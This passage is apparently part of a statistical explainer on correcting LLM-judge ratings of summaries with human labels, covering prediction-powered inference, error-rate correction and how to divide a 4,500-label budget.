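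A poorly scaled judge can make the corrected average less precise than human ratings alone. Suppose a second judge also has a correlation of 0.48 with people, but its scores are as spread out as theirs. The variance of the gap is now 1 + 1 − 0.96 = 1.04, which is higher than the variance of the human ratings themselves. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

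corrected average = human average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on labelled items)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 the judge's scores drop out. When the judge has scored far more items than people have, the best λ is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the human standard deviation to the judge's. The best λ is therefore 1 for the first judge and 0.48 for the second. So a well-fitted regression judge needs little adjustment, while a prompted judge that overuses extreme scores may need a lot.

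With enough labels, the tuned version is never less precise than human ratings alone, but the estimate of λ is unreliable when labels are few. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that the tuned version helps only if the correlation exceeds a level that depends on the number of labels, n. A standard result for a slightly different case, with normally distributed scores, puts this level at 1/√(n − 2). That is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200, so the problem matters mainly for very small samples.

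### How much is each human label worth?

The gain depends on the correlation r between the judge's scores and single human labels. If the judge can score unlimited items, the only uncertainty left comes from the labelled sample, where the relevant variance is

Var(human − λ × judge) = σ_h² + λ²σ_j² − 2λrσ_hσ_j

Here σ_h and σ_j are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores. The variance is lowest when λ = rσ_h/σ_j, and substituting that value gives σ_h²(1 − r²). Each human label is therefore worth 1/(1 − r²) labels used without a judge:

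| Correlation r | Value of one label | Human labels saved | Reduction in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.04 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.48 | 1.30 | 23% | 12% |
| 0.70 | 1.96 | 49% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 81% | 56% |

This agrees with Chaganty and colleagues' formula because r² = ρ²/(1 + γ), which means r already reflects the label noise. The first two rows match the overall correlations that Zhu and colleagues report for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeliberationJudge. DeliberationJudge's correlation is more than twice Claude's, but each label is worth only 25% more with DeliberationJudge than with Claude.

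The relevant r is the correlation within one summarizer's outputs, because each summarizer gets its own correction. A pooled correlation also reflects how well the judge tells good summarizers from bad ones. In Chaganty and colleagues' question-answering data, for example, ROUGE followed the systems' average human scores well, but its correlation with human judgements of one system's answers was only 0.31.

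In DeliberationBank, pooling the summarizers probably has little effect on the correlation of 0.48, since the judge's averages for the five that people graded differ by at most 0.33 points. Pooling the four dimensions and reusing training summaries in the test set could have raised it more. If r were 0.30 on unseen summaries, each label would be worth 1.10 labels used without the judge's scores. The published figures are also rank correlations, while this formula requires Pearson correlations.

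### Can a judge more than double the value of human labels?

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, adding a judge to human labels can't help more than doubling the number of human labels would. The proof covers answers that are either right or wrong, and a judge that marks each one right or wrong. Its key assumption is that the judge's marks are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers. This is likely to hold when an older model judges a newer, better one on a task where judging is about as hard as answering.

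The proof first shows that no unbiased method can beat tuned prediction-powered inference in this setting, so the value of a label is at most 1/(1 − r²). It then shows that r² can't exceed 0.5 under the key assumption, so that value is at most 2.

An example shows why. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge marks 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The judge then makes ten mistakes, as many as the number of wrong answers it is supposed to find. Its usefulness depends on where those mistakes fall:

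| Wrong answers caught (of 10) | Right answers marked wrong (of 90) | r² | Value of one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.44 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

All three judges agree with the truth 90% of the time, but the last one marks everything as right and adds no information. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how many human labels a judge can save.

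A better judge can exceed the limit, which rises to 4 if the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the evaluated model. In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, Dorner and colleagues found values above 2 mainly when leading models judged much weaker ones. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its right-or-wrong marks raised the value, but it stayed below 2 when the evaluated model was about as good as the judge or better.

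The theorem doesn't directly cover summaries rated on a 1-to-5 scale, because there is no rate of correct answers to compare with the judge's accuracy. It could apply if an evaluator reported the share of ratings that are 4 or 5 and the judge's agreement with people was no higher than that share. Dorner and colleagues also name specialized judges with plenty of training data as a possible exception, and DeliberationJudge is at least specialized.

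For subjective ratings, noise in the labels may set a stricter limit. A label is worth more than 2 only if r exceeds 0.71, which is impossible if the reliability of a single label is below 0.5. With the reliability of 0.35 assumed earlier, even a perfect judge would make each label worth 1.54. Collecting several ratings per item would raise r, but it would use labels faster than it increased their value.

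### Correcting the judge's error rates instead

Another approach estimates how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. Applied to summaries, it would estimate the share that people find acceptable:

true share = (share the judge accepts + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

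Sensitivity is the share of acceptable summaries that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unacceptable ones that it rejects. If sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.7, and the judge accepts 60% of a summarizer's output, the corrected share of acceptable summaries is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%.

Unlike prediction-powered inference, this method works even when the labelled sample has a different proportion of acceptable summaries from the summaries being scored. If 75% of the labelled summaries were acceptable, the same judge would accept 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of them, so it would seem to have no bias. Prediction-powered inference would then leave the 60% unchanged, which is 10 points too high, while the error-rate formula would give the correct 50%.

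With a properly drawn sample, error-rate correction can be much less precise than prediction-powered inference. Suppose half the summaries are acceptable and the judge is right 75% of the time on both kinds, which makes r equal to 0.5. With unlimited judge scores, tuned prediction-powered inference is as precise as using 1.33 times as many human labels without the judge. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, error-rate correction is only as precise as using 0.33 times as many, so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works out the general conditions under which methods like prediction-powered inference are more precise.

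Lee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. When a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 for their method to beat using the human labels directly. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot answers. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

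The method also works for rating scales, but the estimates become even less precise. In a simulation with six possible scores, Lee and colleagues' judge gave 312 of 1,000 items a score that 250 should have received. The correction, based on 200 labelled items, brought the average estimate down to 265 but made its standard error five times as large. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that builds the judge's error rates into a constrained statistical model.

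Prediction-powered inference is the simpler way to correct an average of DeliberationJudge's decimal scores. Error-rate correction is more useful when an evaluator has to reuse old labels from a sample with a different mix of good and bad summaries. It still requires the judge's error rates to be the same for the old and new summaries, and a change in style or length could alter those rates.

### Which labels can correct the judge?

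Labels used to train the judge can't also correct it. Training with squared error pushes the average error on those labels towards zero, so a correction based on them would be close to zero even if the judge overrated the same summarizer's new summaries by 0.2 points. DeliberationBank's test labels are also unsuitable, because most of the summaries they cover probably appeared in training too. The labels used for correction should come from new summaries and shouldn't be used to choose the judge's training settings.

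Every summarizer also needs its own correction labels, because the judge may overrate one and underrate another. Adding the same correction to all 18 averages would leave their order unchanged, and correcting only the five that people graded would make them hard to compare with the other 13. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise recommends against sharing a correction between models without a good reason, and notes that even a small remaining bias can put the wrong model ahead when two are nearly tied.

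Correcting for a suspected bias without human labels can make a judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that removing the effect of length from a judge's verdicts on SummEval made it worse at identifying the best summaries. People had also tended to give longer summaries higher scores, so length was partly a sign of quality. Human labels avoid this problem because the evaluator can use them to measure the judge's error directly, without guessing its cause.

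### Dividing 4,500 labels

Suppose an evaluator can afford 4,500 human ratings and wants to compare the average scores of 18 summarizers. One reasonable division is:

- 1,800 for training (100 per summarizer)
- 540 for testing (30 per summarizer), to choose the training settings and estimate r
- 2,160 for correction (120 per summarizer)

The table compares this plan with three others. It assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of one point and that the judge scores unlimited items. The correlations are also assumptions, based loosely on Zhu and colleagues' results. The last plan uses the 900 labels not used for training for both testing and correction, which is acceptable only if those labels don't influence which judge is chosen.

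| Plan | Training labels | Correction labels per summarizer | Assumed r | 95% interval, one average | 95% interval, difference between two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0 | 250 (used directly) | none | ±0.12 | ±0.18 |
| Prompted judge | 0 | 250 | 0.27 | ±0.12 | ±0.17 |
| Division above | 1,800 | 120 | 0.40 | ±0.16 | ±0.23 |
| 80% for training | 3,600 | 50 | 0.48 | ±0.24 | ±0.34 |

For a single comparison of averages, both plans that train a judge are less precise than asking people directly. A judge with a correlation of 0.48 saves 23% of the human labels, so to improve precision, training and testing it would have to use less than 23% of the label budget, or about 1,040 labels. DeliberationJudge needed 3,600 for training alone.

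Reusing the judge across many summarizers can make up for the 3,600 labels used to train it. If an evaluator would otherwise collect 250 ratings for each summarizer, a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings saves about 58 of them. The total savings would exceed the 3,600 training labels after about 63 summarizers, as long as the judge worked equally well on all of them. The judge scores every opinion, but a claim about a particular group, such as people with unusual opinions, still requires human labels from that group to correct the scores.

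None of these plans could reliably separate the top six summarizers, whose averages span only 0.14 points. Narrowing the interval for the difference between two summarizers to ±0.10 would take about 770 ratings per summarizer without a judge, or 590 with a judge whose correlation is 0.48. (*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for planning sample sizes.) An evaluator who cares mainly about the top six could use all 2,160 correction labels in the suggested division on them, 360 each, which would narrow the interval from ±0.23 to ±0.13.
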